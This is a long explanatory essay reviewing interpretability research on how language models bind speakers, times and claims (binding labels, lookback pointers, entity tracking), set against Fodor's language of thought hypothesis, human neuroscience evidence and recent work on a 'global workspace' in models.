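Swapping one set of labels made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping both sets restored the original places. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The labels also worked outside the task that produced them. On texts with three people, where guessing gives 33%, labels calculated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for labels from a task about fruits, 71% for labels from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% for labels from short biographies.

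Feng and Steinhardt also created new labels by mixing existing ones. The model could distinguish two people when their labels were far apart, but its accuracy fell towards chance (50%) when the labels were close together. Overlapping speaker vectors cause the same kind of confusion in the invented example.

A probe that can read these labels can also reconstruct what the text claims. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, describe the *propositional probes* that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built in 2024, which use a binding subspace to extract logical statements from activations. In one test, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. A probe should link "female" to the CEO, against the stereotype. Dai and colleagues report that their method finds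 the right person with 95% accuracy when the text fits the stereotype and 94% when it contradicts it, and that it outperforms the earlier method.

### Looking back for the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced such labels from the text to the answer. They mainly tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, on short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer is "unknown" if the character neither filled the container in question nor saw someone fill it.

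They concluded that the model finds "coffee" in five steps.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Bob" and "Carla" carry labels for "first character" and "second character". Those at "bottle" and "cup" carry labels for "first object" and "second object".
2. The token "coffee" receives copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, and has its own label for "second drink". All three are present in layers 33 to 38.
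3. When the model reads the question, it copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token, from which it will produce the answer.
4. Attention at the final token compares these copies with the labels at each drink. They match those at "coffee", so attention fetches the label "second drink".
5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label in the same way to fetch the word "coffee".

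Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a *lookback*. The copy of a label at the question is a *pointer*, and the copy beside the stored information is an *address*. Both come from the same earlier word. The pointer goes into an attention query and the address into a key, and their match directs attention to the stored information. Since later text determines what a model will have to predict, it makes sense to store addresses while reading and look up details only when they are needed.

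The best evidence comes from copying an activation between two stories, which made the model give an answer that was correct for neither. In the second story, Carla first fills a cup with tea, and Bob then fills a bottle with water. The researchers copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the word. When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". The copied state must have encoded something like "the first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the original. An association between Carla and coffee, or between cups and hot drinks, can't explain this answer.

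Further swaps tested the labels stored in the story itself. Telling the same story in the opposite order gives each drink the other's labels. Exchanging the drinks' activations between the two versions, in layers 33 to 38, made the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee". In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported that only a 14-dimensional subspace was involved at these tokens, though each activation has thousands of dimensions. Exchanging the labels at the names and containers did not have this effect, because the pointer and the address both changed and still matched. When the researchers made the same exchange but kept the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model answered "beer".

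The swaps only used stories that the model answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. Many models can't do the task reliably. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of these questions correctly, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 53% for Gemma-3-27B. The stories are also simpler than the sentence about Anna and Ben, who disagree about the same shop. In the stories, each character fills a different container, so no two characters have conflicting beliefs about the same thing.

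### When one character can see another

In other stories, Prakash and colleagues added the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." The model should then answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee, although he never touched it.

To find out how the model uses the added sentences about visibility, the researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying the activations at those sentences in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither swap worked alone, but copying both did. A lookback would explain this gap, since replacing only the pointer or only the address would leave the two mismatched.

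It's less clear what the model retrieves. The results fit the idea that it retrieves Carla's label, which then gives it access to what she knows, but stories with only two characters can't rule out other possibilities. Tracking who knows what also matters in ordinary conversations. If Marta asks an assistant to draft a letter to Mr Novak, it has to remember that he hasn't seen what she told it about her finances.

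### More than a few speakers

A model needs only the labels "first" and "second" to tell two characters apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on lists of up to 20 groups of linked items, and found that labels based on position work well near the start and end of a list but become unreliable in the middle.

A short list illustrates their method: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" In a second list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is "What does Ann love?" The researchers copied the activation at the last token from the second list into the first, just before the model retrieved the answer. The model's answer then depends on what this activation represents.

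| Mechanism | What the copied activation represents | Answer in the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. Answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted usually came from a group close to the position in the copied activation. The labels of neighbouring groups seem to overlap, as in the leak between Anna and Ben. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise, and models use them to make up for the weaker positional one.

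To test whether the reflexive mechanism is just the answer itself, the researchers changed the second list so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the first. Copying the activation at the same layer as before didn't make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier activation therefore contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first list.

Models need a pointer from a claim to its speaker because a token can't attend to later tokens. To answer "What did Ben say?", a model can search for the claim that carries information about Ben. But in "Ben said in June that it was shut", his name comes before the claim, so the activation at "Ben" can't contain anything about the claim. To answer "Who said that it was shut?", the model has to find the claim first and then use its pointer to Ben. The model may therefore use different mechanisms to retrieve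 the same fact for the two questions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of each item *i*:

score(i) = a bell curve around the copied position + a bonus if *i* is the lexical answer + a bonus if *i* is the reflexive answer.

The bell curve widens towards the middle of the list. On one model and task, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 with the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula that always chose the item at the copied position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

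Adding about 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated information about position for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Long conversations combine both difficulties, many speakers and a lot of text between their statements, so a model that correctly attributes two claims in a short text may confuse them in a long one.

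### When the facts change

Binding a claim to a time also means tracking changes. Ben may say in June that the shop is shut and take it back in July. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using seven boxes whose contents change. The text describes the boxes, then lists instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", followed by a question about what one box contains.

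Tang and colleagues found no sign that CodeLlama-13B updates a record of all seven boxes after every instruction. At the final token, probes identified whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Probes for the location of every object, regardless of which box the question was about, stayed below 30%, where guessing gives about 12%. The model apparently gathers the information it needs once the question specifies a box. Emotion vectors similarly become active again when a later word refers to the person who has the emotion. A complete record of the boxes could still exist across many tokens or in a form that linear probes can't detect.

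The model also didn't seem to work through the instructions in order from layer to layer. If it had, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but they found both at about the same depth.

The model adds objects much as it stores the original ones. It uses partly different attention heads, but a subspace that carries the position of an original object also works for an added one. It removes objects less reliably. According to Tang and colleagues, the model marks a removed object with a tag that suppresses it everywhere, not just in the box it came from, which causes predictable errors. If a model handled retractions in the same way, then after Ben took back his claim that the shop was shut, it might suppress "shut" even when asked about someone else who still said so.

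### A grid of people and relations

Most of these experiments link a fact to one thing at a time. Dai and colleagues used texts closer to the sentence about Anna and Ben, in which a model needs two pieces of information to find a fact. For example, one text says where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now, so the model has to know both which man and which relation a question is about.

A regression fitted to the activations at the city names predicts two numbers, the order of the person and the order of the relation. Two to five directions were enough to predict both almost perfectly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Plotted along the two main directions, the activations form a grid, with people along one side and relations along the other.

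To test whether the models use this grid, Dai and colleagues asked analogy questions such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Sean lives in Perm. The model has to work out the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose". When they shifted the relation number at "Perm" by one, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer for the next relation rose. Shifting the person's number raised the score of the next person's answer in the same way. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in a random subspace had little effect.

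Positions in the grid depend on meaning as well as order. Relations with similar meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, were closer together than unrelated ones. Dai and colleagues also tried to show that grids from different topics share a structure, by adding a shift that aligned them. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which would align almost any two arrangements. Most of their texts were artificial. In a standard collection of real documents, they found the pattern in passages that resembled the training examples, but they didn't investigate how far it holds in natural writing generally.

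### Do pointers and retrieval amount to structure?

A structured representation has reusable parts whose arrangement matters, and the labels meet this description in short texts. A model uses the same kind of label with different names and, at least partly, across different tasks. Swapping two labels changes which facts go together without changing the facts themselves, and moving a pointer can produce an answer that fits neither original text. The grid suggests that models can also change one part of a binding while keeping the other. These results are much better evidence of structure than the ability to read both "Ben" and "shut" with a probe.

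However, this structure is spread across the text. The model has labels at several tokens and a procedure for matching them when a question requires it, so there may be no single activation that represents "Ben said in June that the shop was shut". This still meets the definition above, because later computation uses the labels, and the way they are arranged determines the answer. It doesn't settle whether the structure resembles a sentence in an inner language.

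The labels also interfere with one another in long lists, and models fall back on other mechanisms that work better for some questions than for others. None of these experiments tested a claim inside another claim, such as "Anna said that Ben had said that the shop was shut". The model would have to bind "shut" to Ben and then bind Ben's whole claim to Anna, and a single label for each statement can't represent both bindings.

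### Varying speaker, time and claim together

None of these experiments varied speaker, time and claim together. A future experiment could do so by using texts in which each person speaks in both months and says something different each time.

| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | The shop was open | The shop was shut |
| Ben | The shop was empty | The shop was full |

To answer "What did Ben say in June?", the model needs both the speaker and the month. Researchers could look for one subspace for the speaker and another for the month, then swap them separately and together. Swapping only the speaker should change the answer to "shut", swapping only the month should change it to "empty", and swapping both should change it to "open". If the model has only one label for each statement, a swap would replace the speaker and the month together, so the swap could produce "open" but not "shut"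 or "empty".

The four statements should appear in every order, so that June sometimes comes before May. Otherwise, a state that seems to represent the month may represent only the order of mention, as many of the labels above do. Some texts should give the date indirectly, as in "a month later". The claims should also move between statements from text to text. Sometimes two people should make the same claim, because separate bindings to speaker and month would fail in that case.

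Researchers could test recombination by finding the subspaces with some names and months and then trying them on others. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes such a test for binding identifiers, which are taken from one half of the names and tested on the other half. Researchers could also leave out one combination, such as Ben in June, and check whether the swaps still produce it.

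Finally, the questions should test more than whether the model can repeat a claim. If Ben said in June, "The shop will reopen next month", the model should say that he meant July and, in a conversation dated March of the following year, describe the reopening in the past tense. Moving his statement to May should change the model's answer from July to June without changing its answers about Anna's claims.

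## What does the language of thought hypothesis say about brains, and how well is it supported?

The *language of thought hypothesis* holds that people think in an inner code, often called Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences. The philosopher William of Ockham worked out a version in the fourteenth century, and Jerry Fodor revived the idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975).

### What Fodor claimed

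Suppose Marta believes that Mr Novak owes her money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives Fodor's account of such a belief as follows:

X believes that p if and only if X believes* some mental symbol S whose meaning is that p.

Believing* is a relation between a person and a symbol. Marta believes* a symbol S if S functions as a belief in her mind. For instance, S might serve as a premise when she reasons, and combine with her wish for the money to make her write a letter.

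Fodor also held that S literally has parts, which occur in someone's head whenever S does. Each symbol in OWES(NOVAK, MARTA) keeps its meaning in OWES(MARTA, NOVAK). Only the syntax, the way the symbols are arranged, makes the two sentences differ.

Finally, he claimed that mental processes respond to syntax. Someone who believes that Mr Novak owes money and the roof leaks can conclude that the roof leaks. A mechanism could do this by deleting everything up to and including the symbol AND, without any information about roofs or debts. Logicians had already shown that rules of this kind can lead from true premises to true conclusions. Fodor thought this explained how a physical brain can reason.

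Unlike English, Mentalese has no sounds, and infants and animals could have it too. Fodor also claimed that people don't learn its basic symbols. Critics found this preposterous for concepts such as CARBURETTOR, but one can reject the claim and still accept the rest of the hypothesis.

Dennett objected to the hypothesis with an example. He had heard the designer of a chess program say that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the rival program's moves, although no symbol inside it meant anything like that. Fodor could reply that this was one of the tacit rules his view allows, but then behaving as if one believed something would no longer be evidence of a sentence in Mentalese.

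### Why thought might need a syntax

The argument from productivity starts from the fact that people can have thoughts they have never had before. They can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter, and so on, limited only by patience and memory. A finite brain can't store an unlimited list of thoughts, but it could produce them from a limited stock of symbols and rules for combining them, if the rules can be applied again to their own results. Critics see no need to explain an unlimited ability, since nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts.

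The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on infinity. According to an Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry by two defenders of the hypothesis, anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. If people stored each thought whole, some of them should be able to think one and not the other, just as a tourist with a phrasebook can ask where the station is but say nothing else about it. If thoughts consist of reusable symbols, anyone who can think one can rearrange its symbols to think the other.

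In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used both arguments against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. They granted that someone could build a systematic network, but argued that it would be just as easy to build one that represents "John loves Mary" and can't represent "Mary loves John". The theory that minds are networks therefore doesn't explain why all minds are systematic. They said connectionists could solve this by building symbols and syntax into their networks, but would then only be describing how a brain implements a language of thought.

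Smolensky rejected this choice. His tensor products give a network structured representations whose parts are not literally present in the whole, although a calculation can recover them. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that absent parts can't cause anything, so they can't explain systematic reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers had by then trained a small network to turn encoded active sentences directly into encoded passive ones, without first extracting their parts. A process can evidently respond to structure that is only implicit in the encoding. Others, such as Murat Aydede, conclude that such a network would still have a language of thought, realised in an unusual way.

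Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint also applies to symbolic systems. A programmer can write one whose grammar allows JOHN only as the lover and MARY only as the loved. Symbols produce systematic thought only if the grammar treats all names alike, and we would still need to explain why it does. Evolution or learning might explain this, since an animal that has to keep track of who is chasing whom will encounter both A chasing B and B chasing A, but evolution or learning could also make a network systematic in the same way.

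*Explainability Through Systematicity* challenges an earlier step in the argument by distinguishing the activity of thinking from what someone thinks. The contents "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" are related however a brain represents them, and Fodor agreed that a complex content doesn't imply a complex mental state. His argument therefore has to rest on a fact about thinkers, that those who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other. Most of the evidence for this comes from people's use of language.

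### Six properties instead of one

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, mostly set these older arguments aside. They list six properties of a language of thought and look for them in perception, in infants and animals, and in quick, intuitive judgement, where natural language should matter least.

| Property | What it means | A contrasting case |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Removing PINK from PINK SQUARE leaves SQUARE | In a picture, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape |
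| Role-filler independence | JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved | Moving a marker on a map also changes its relation to everything else on the map |
| Predicate–argument structure | Applying SMOKES to JOHN gives something true or false | A photograph can be accurate, but it doesn't single out John and then say something of him |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF | A picture of an empty park stands in for "there is no rabbit in the park" |
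| Inferential promiscuity | Thoughts enter into inferences automatically, without the help of a natural language | One idea calls up another through habit |
| Abstract content | BOTTLE stands for bottles of any shape or colour | An image of a bottle has a particular shape |

A language of thought doesn't need all six properties, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that minds also use images, maps and other formats. They claim that the properties tend to occur together, so finding one in some part of the mind makes the others more likely.

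Some of their best evidence for logical operators comes from experiments by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman (2016), who taught adults invented words from examples. A "wudsy", for instance, might be the tallest object that is blue or green. The researchers modelled a learner who weighs possible rules by

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule),

where shorter rules have a higher P(rule). Which rules are short depends on the symbols the learner starts with. Someone with a symbol for OR needs it once to write "blue or green". Someone whose only operator is NAND ("not both") has to write (blue NAND blue) NAND (green NAND green), with three operators, and should find the word harder to learn. Models without logical operators fitted people's answers worst. Models with a single operator did better, models with the full set of AND, OR, NOT and IF better still, and those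 that also had symbols such as ALL and SOME did best.

In one of thirty published commentaries, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) replies that the objects in this experiment had features that are easy to name and recombine. In other tasks, adults struggle with logical rules such as "one or the other but not both", and children under about five find even simple rules hard to learn. Adults learn a rule more easily when its parts have familiar names, which suggests that ordinary language helps them learn it. These difficulties don't refute the hypothesis, since a mind could have the symbol OR and still be slow to find the right rule. But they make it harder to infer from educated adults' good performance that the symbol is a basic part of everyone's mind.

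There is better evidence that logic can affect people without conscious effort. When people judge whether a statement is true, they are slower to reject a false one if it follows logically from premises they have just read. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that this happens even when experimenters tell them to ignore the logic, or give them another task to do at the same time.

Tests of infants and animals avoid the influence of language but are hard to interpret. In one common test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. A child who chooses the other cup may have inferred "A or B; not A; therefore B", or may only be avoiding the empty cup. A stricter version has two pairs of cups with one reward in each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, its partner must hold a reward, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance. A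 child who avoids the empty cup and guesses among the other three would choose the certain one a third of the time. Even a child who does better might be imagining where the rewards could be rather than using logic. The psychologist Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, argues that there is no good evidence that animals, or children who don't yet have language, make such logical inferences. If she is right, logical operators are missing from the minds in which the six properties were supposed to occur together.

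### Other formats, and other meanings of "language"

Research on perception provides evidence that mental representations have separate constituents. People keep a temporary record, called an *object file*, of each object they are watching, and they can follow an object while its colour changes. They may remember a book's colour but forget whether it was open, or the reverse, and they sometimes attribute one object's colour to another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues infer that the record has separate parts for the object and each of its features, much as a sentence has a subject and predicates.

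Two other commentators, Attah and Machery, argue that such evidence also fits the other formats that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept. For example, a visual system with one map for colours and another for shapes could lose or misplace a colour without losing the shape.

Lupyan doubts that people treat the role of agent as a single abstract slot, although role-filler independence seems well suited to "who did what to whom". He and Lilia Rissman asked people to sort scenes by who was acting and who was acted on, without telling them the rule. About 40% didn't discover it in the time they had. The others applied it more readily to new scenes that resembled the training examples or contained a typical agent. A slot that accepts any filler equally shouldn't produce this pattern, although resemblance might have affected how people recognised the agent rather than how they represented the role.

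The claim that the six properties cluster has its own problem. McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of LoTs*, ask whether the properties are signs of a language of thought or are what it consists of. If they are signs, some underlying mechanism must make them occur together, but if they are what it consists of, there is nothing further for them to indicate. Part of the clustering also follows from the definitions, because Quilty-Dunn and colleagues usually count something as predicate–argument structure only if it has discrete constituents and role-filler independence.

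Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, accepts much of their conclusion but thinks it too modest. He finds it plausible that thoughts have sentence-like structure, but he distinguishes this from the view that thinking consists of computation over the symbols in those thoughts. A network could combine BIDEN and PRESIDENT into a structured thought while computing only with units that mean nothing individually. Fodor defended computation over symbols in his 1975 book, and connectionists mainly rejected that view, but five of the six properties are defined without reference to computation and the sixth doesn't require it. Chalmers argues that models like the one for "wudsy" don't settle the matter because they usually describe which conclusions a learner should draw, without specifying how a brain draws them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues maintain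 that many of these models are meant to test the format in which people think.

*The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), a reply to commentaries, defends the hypothesis as a guide to further experiments. The psychological evidence supports this more modest position fairly well. Some thoughts seem to have reusable parts, but it is much less certain that one logical code underlies thinking in general.

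### Looking for roles in the brain

All of this evidence comes from people's behaviour, which very different arrangements of neurons could produce. Nina Kazanina and David Poeppel argued in 2023 that the necessary neural ingredients exist, and pointed to cells in rodents that respond to borders, objects or the direction of the head. But a brain could have these ingredients without using them to build mental sentences. Nobody has identified a neural state as a symbol of Mentalese, so whether the brain has a language of thought remains contested.

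Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene came closest to one part of it in "An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex" (2015). They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons. People read sentences such as "The truck hit the ball" and "The ball hit the truck", which use the same words but swap the roles. Some sentences were passive, such as "The ball was hit by the truck", so the agent didn't always come first. A classifier could distinguish the two meanings from activity in a region on the left side of the brain, a little above the ear. Activity there also predicted how the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded to sentences whose emotional weight depends on the roles, such as a grandfather kicking a baby rather than the reverse.

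In a second experiment, Frankland and Greene built sentences from a small set of nouns and verbs, so that each noun appeared in both roles. One patch of the region carried information about who acted, and a neighbouring patch about who was acted on. They compared the patches to registers, which hold the current values of variables in a computer's processor.

This is good evidence that the brain separates the two roles, but weaker evidence that it uses symbols. A computer can use the same code for "dog" in either register, but the experiment doesn't show that the brain uses the same code for "dog" in both patches. If the codes were unrelated, the brain would have one representation for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on, which isn't what Fodor proposed. The classifier is also a probe in the sense used above, and nobody altered the activity in either patch to see whether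 people then misunderstood the sentence. The link with the amygdala suggests that other regions use the information, but it is a correlation. Each sentence also described a single event, so the experiment didn't test how the brain represents one claim inside another.

Everyone in these experiments was reading, so the two patches might also be for understanding sentences rather than for thinking. Evelina Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" (2024) that language and thought depend on different parts of the brain. Some people who have lost most of their ability to understand or produce sentences after a stroke can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what other people believe. In healthy people, the brain's language network responds strongly to sentences but little or not at all to these tasks.

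This evidence counts against the view that people think in English or Dutch. It is compatible with Mentalese, which Fodor always distinguished from spoken languages. Piantadosi himself builds models with an inner code. But the evidence doesn't show that the thinking these patients can still do has the form of sentences.

### How brains keep track of the speaker

Listeners take the speaker into account almost immediately. In "The Neural Integration of Speaker and Message" (2008), Jos Van Berkum and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people listening to Dutch sentences. Some sentences didn't fit the voice, as when a young child said "Every evening I drink some wine before I go to sleep", or a man wished he looked like Britney Spears. The mismatched words produced a larger N400 than the same words in a suitable voice. The N400 is a negative shift in voltage that usually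 follows words that are hard to fit into a sentence. The difference appeared within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the start of the word, too early for listeners to have worked out the literal meaning of the whole sentence before considering who was speaking.

The speed of the response doesn't show what kind of representation produces it. A listener's brain might represent the speaker as a child and use this to predict what comes next. Or it might have learned that high-pitched voices and the word "wine" rarely go together. The sentences relied on stereotypes about age, sex and class, so either explanation could account for the response. A message that is odd only when one person says it, such as a friend who never drinks, would better distinguish the two explanations.

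Remembering who said something is a different task, and people often have to infer the answer. According to the *source-monitoring framework* of Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay (1993), people usually judge a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much detail of a voice or place it contains and how much mental effort went into it, rather than by retrieving a label that names the source. A memory with a vivid sound probably came from somebody else, while a memory of thinking something up is probably of the person's own idea.

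The framework predicts when people will make mistakes. In an experiment that Johnson, Mary Ann Foley and Kevin Leach published in 1988, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. Those who imagined the words in the speaker's voice later had more trouble telling which words the speaker had said than those who imagined them in their own voice. In other experiments, people in groups took turns naming members of a category and later claimed some of each other's answers as their own.

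The brain can make these errors and still represent the speaker during a conversation. It must link voices, faces and places to what people said, or memories would contain nothing to infer the source from. But the links are partial and of several kinds. Somebody who remembers hearing that the shop was shut may forget that Ben said it but still remember that the voice was a man's.

### How brains keep track of time

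Neuroscientists have found cells that track time over short periods. In a 2011 experiment, Christopher MacDonald, Howard Eichenbaum and colleagues had rats wait about ten seconds between an object and a smell. Different cells in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, fired at successive moments of the wait, so the pattern of activity indicated how much time had passed. When the researchers changed the length of the wait, many of these *time cells* fired at different moments than before. Researchers have since recorded similar cells in people memorising lists of words. These people had epilepsy and had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

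Time cells are among the clearest examples of neurons that encode a contextual variable, but what they encode is the time since a recent event. Because this code restarts at each trial, it can help to put events in order, but a person couldn't work out from it that the year is 2026. People rely on memory, calendars and one another to know the year.

Oliver Sacks described a former sailor, Jimmie G., who had severe amnesia from alcohol-related brain damage and believed in 1975 that it was 1945. He gave his age as nineteen and named Truman as president. He described his schooldays in the past tense but switched to the present tense when he reached his time in the navy. His stated year, age and verb tenses all fitted the same date, as one would expect if they depended on a single sense of the present. However, this is one case from a book for general readers, and journalists have since found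 reason to doubt details in some of Sacks's case histories.

Armin Schnider and colleagues studied disorientation more systematically in "Disorientation in amnesia" (1996). They showed amnesic patients a series of pictures and asked them to point out any repeats. Later they showed the same pictures in a new order and asked patients to point out only repeats within the new series. Every picture was now familiar, so patients had to distinguish pictures they had already seen in this series from those they had seen only in the earlier one. Confusion between the two series predicted patients' disorientation better than their ability to store new information did. Knowing what time it is seems to depend partly on not mistaking memories of the past for the present.

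## Where does the comparison between language models and a language of thought break down?

Researchers have found that language models use the same internal states for a concept across several languages and tasks, much as the language of thought hypothesis says people do. The comparison is weaker where the hypothesis requires those states to combine like words in a sentence. It also has to be made separately for speakers and for dates.

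### One concept in three languages

Anthropic likened some of its findings to a universal "language of thought" in "Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model" (2025), a summary of research on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active and led to a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

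The researchers also changed one part at a time. When they replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave a word for "little". When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word for "cold". Like the symbols of Mentalese, these features don't belong to any one spoken language, and they work in more than one combination.

A language of thought has a grammar as well as a vocabulary. The concepts in "the opposite of small" combine in only one sensible way, so a model needs only the right two features to answer. "Novak owes Marta" and "Marta owes Novak" contain the same concepts in different roles, so a model could confuse them even if it shared every concept between languages.

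### Learning what "wudsy" means

Some of the best evidence for logical symbols in human thought came from the experiments in which adults learned words such as "wudsy" from examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the same task. The models received descriptions of each object's size, colour and shape instead of pictures, and had to say which objects in each set the new word described. The rule for a word could apply to one object at a time, such as "blue or small, but not both", or compare objects, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

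Across four experiments, language models fitted people's answers at least as well as the Bayesian models that start with logical symbols such as AND, OR and NOT. The language models started without such symbols but might have learned an equivalent set from text, in which case they would be carrying out the Bayesian solution in a network. Loo and colleagues think this unlikely, because the two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules people infer. A network might have learned operators that do only part of what AND does, or that work differently for different subject matter.

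The result doesn't show how children acquire logical concepts, since language models train on huge amounts of text written by people who already have those concepts. The written descriptions also gave the models a name for every feature, and Lupyan had objected that easily named features made the original task easier for people.

Still, the result matters for the debate about brains, because the good fit of the Bayesian models was a reason to think that people have the symbols those models start with. That reason is weaker if a system with no built-in symbols fits equally well. So this experiment makes language models look more like people, but it doesn't support Fodor's theory of either.

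### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked in language models for something like the *global workspace* that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. According to global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately, and a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it for reasoning, speech and deliberate action.

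People can usually put the contents of this workspace into words, so the researchers searched for activations that make a model ready to produce a particular word. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, works in three steps.

1. It calculates how a tiny change to the activation at one layer and token would change the vectors in the final layer, at that token and all later ones.
2. It averages these effects over many tokens in a thousand texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

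 J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(this layer, token t), for all t′ ≥ t.

3. It multiplies an activation by J and then applies the model's usual calculation for turning final vectors into words. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The averaging matters because an activation for "spider" might make "eight" more likely in one text and "web" in another. Over a thousand texts, these context-specific effects largely cancel out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make "spider" more likely. The researchers call the patterns they find this way the *J-space*. Each pattern combines a few word directions, and the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in a layer's activations.

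According to Anthropic, when the direction for "France" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was replaced with the one for "China", the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Researchers have not yet run this test of shared use on a model's representation of the present year.

In another swap, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. This affected some tasks but not others.

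| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

The model evidently has more than one state that depends on the language of the text. The one in the J-space guides answers to questions, while others keep the grammar and vocabulary Spanish. When the researchers removed the most active J-space contents, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in passages, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

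### What the invited commentators dispute

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. They accept much of the evidence but disagree about how much it establishes. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory of a workspace in the brain, call the discovery a landmark but list differences between brains and language models. For example, loops between brain regions keep a thought active, whereas information passes through a model's layers only once for each token.

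Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness separate three claims. A model might have some representations that it can report and use flexibly. These might also form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The stream might also connect specialised modules, as the theory describes in brains. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. They point out that the lens selects directions for their large average effect on later words, so the influence of these directions on many parts of the network is not very surprising. But a large effect could also have produced nonsense, so this doesn't explain why the answers after a swap were right for China.

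Their other objection bears directly on the language of thought. The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it has separate directions for "dog", "DOG" and "chien" but none for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Its output is a list of words without syntax, so a list of "Novak", "Marta" and "debt" wouldn't show who owed whom.

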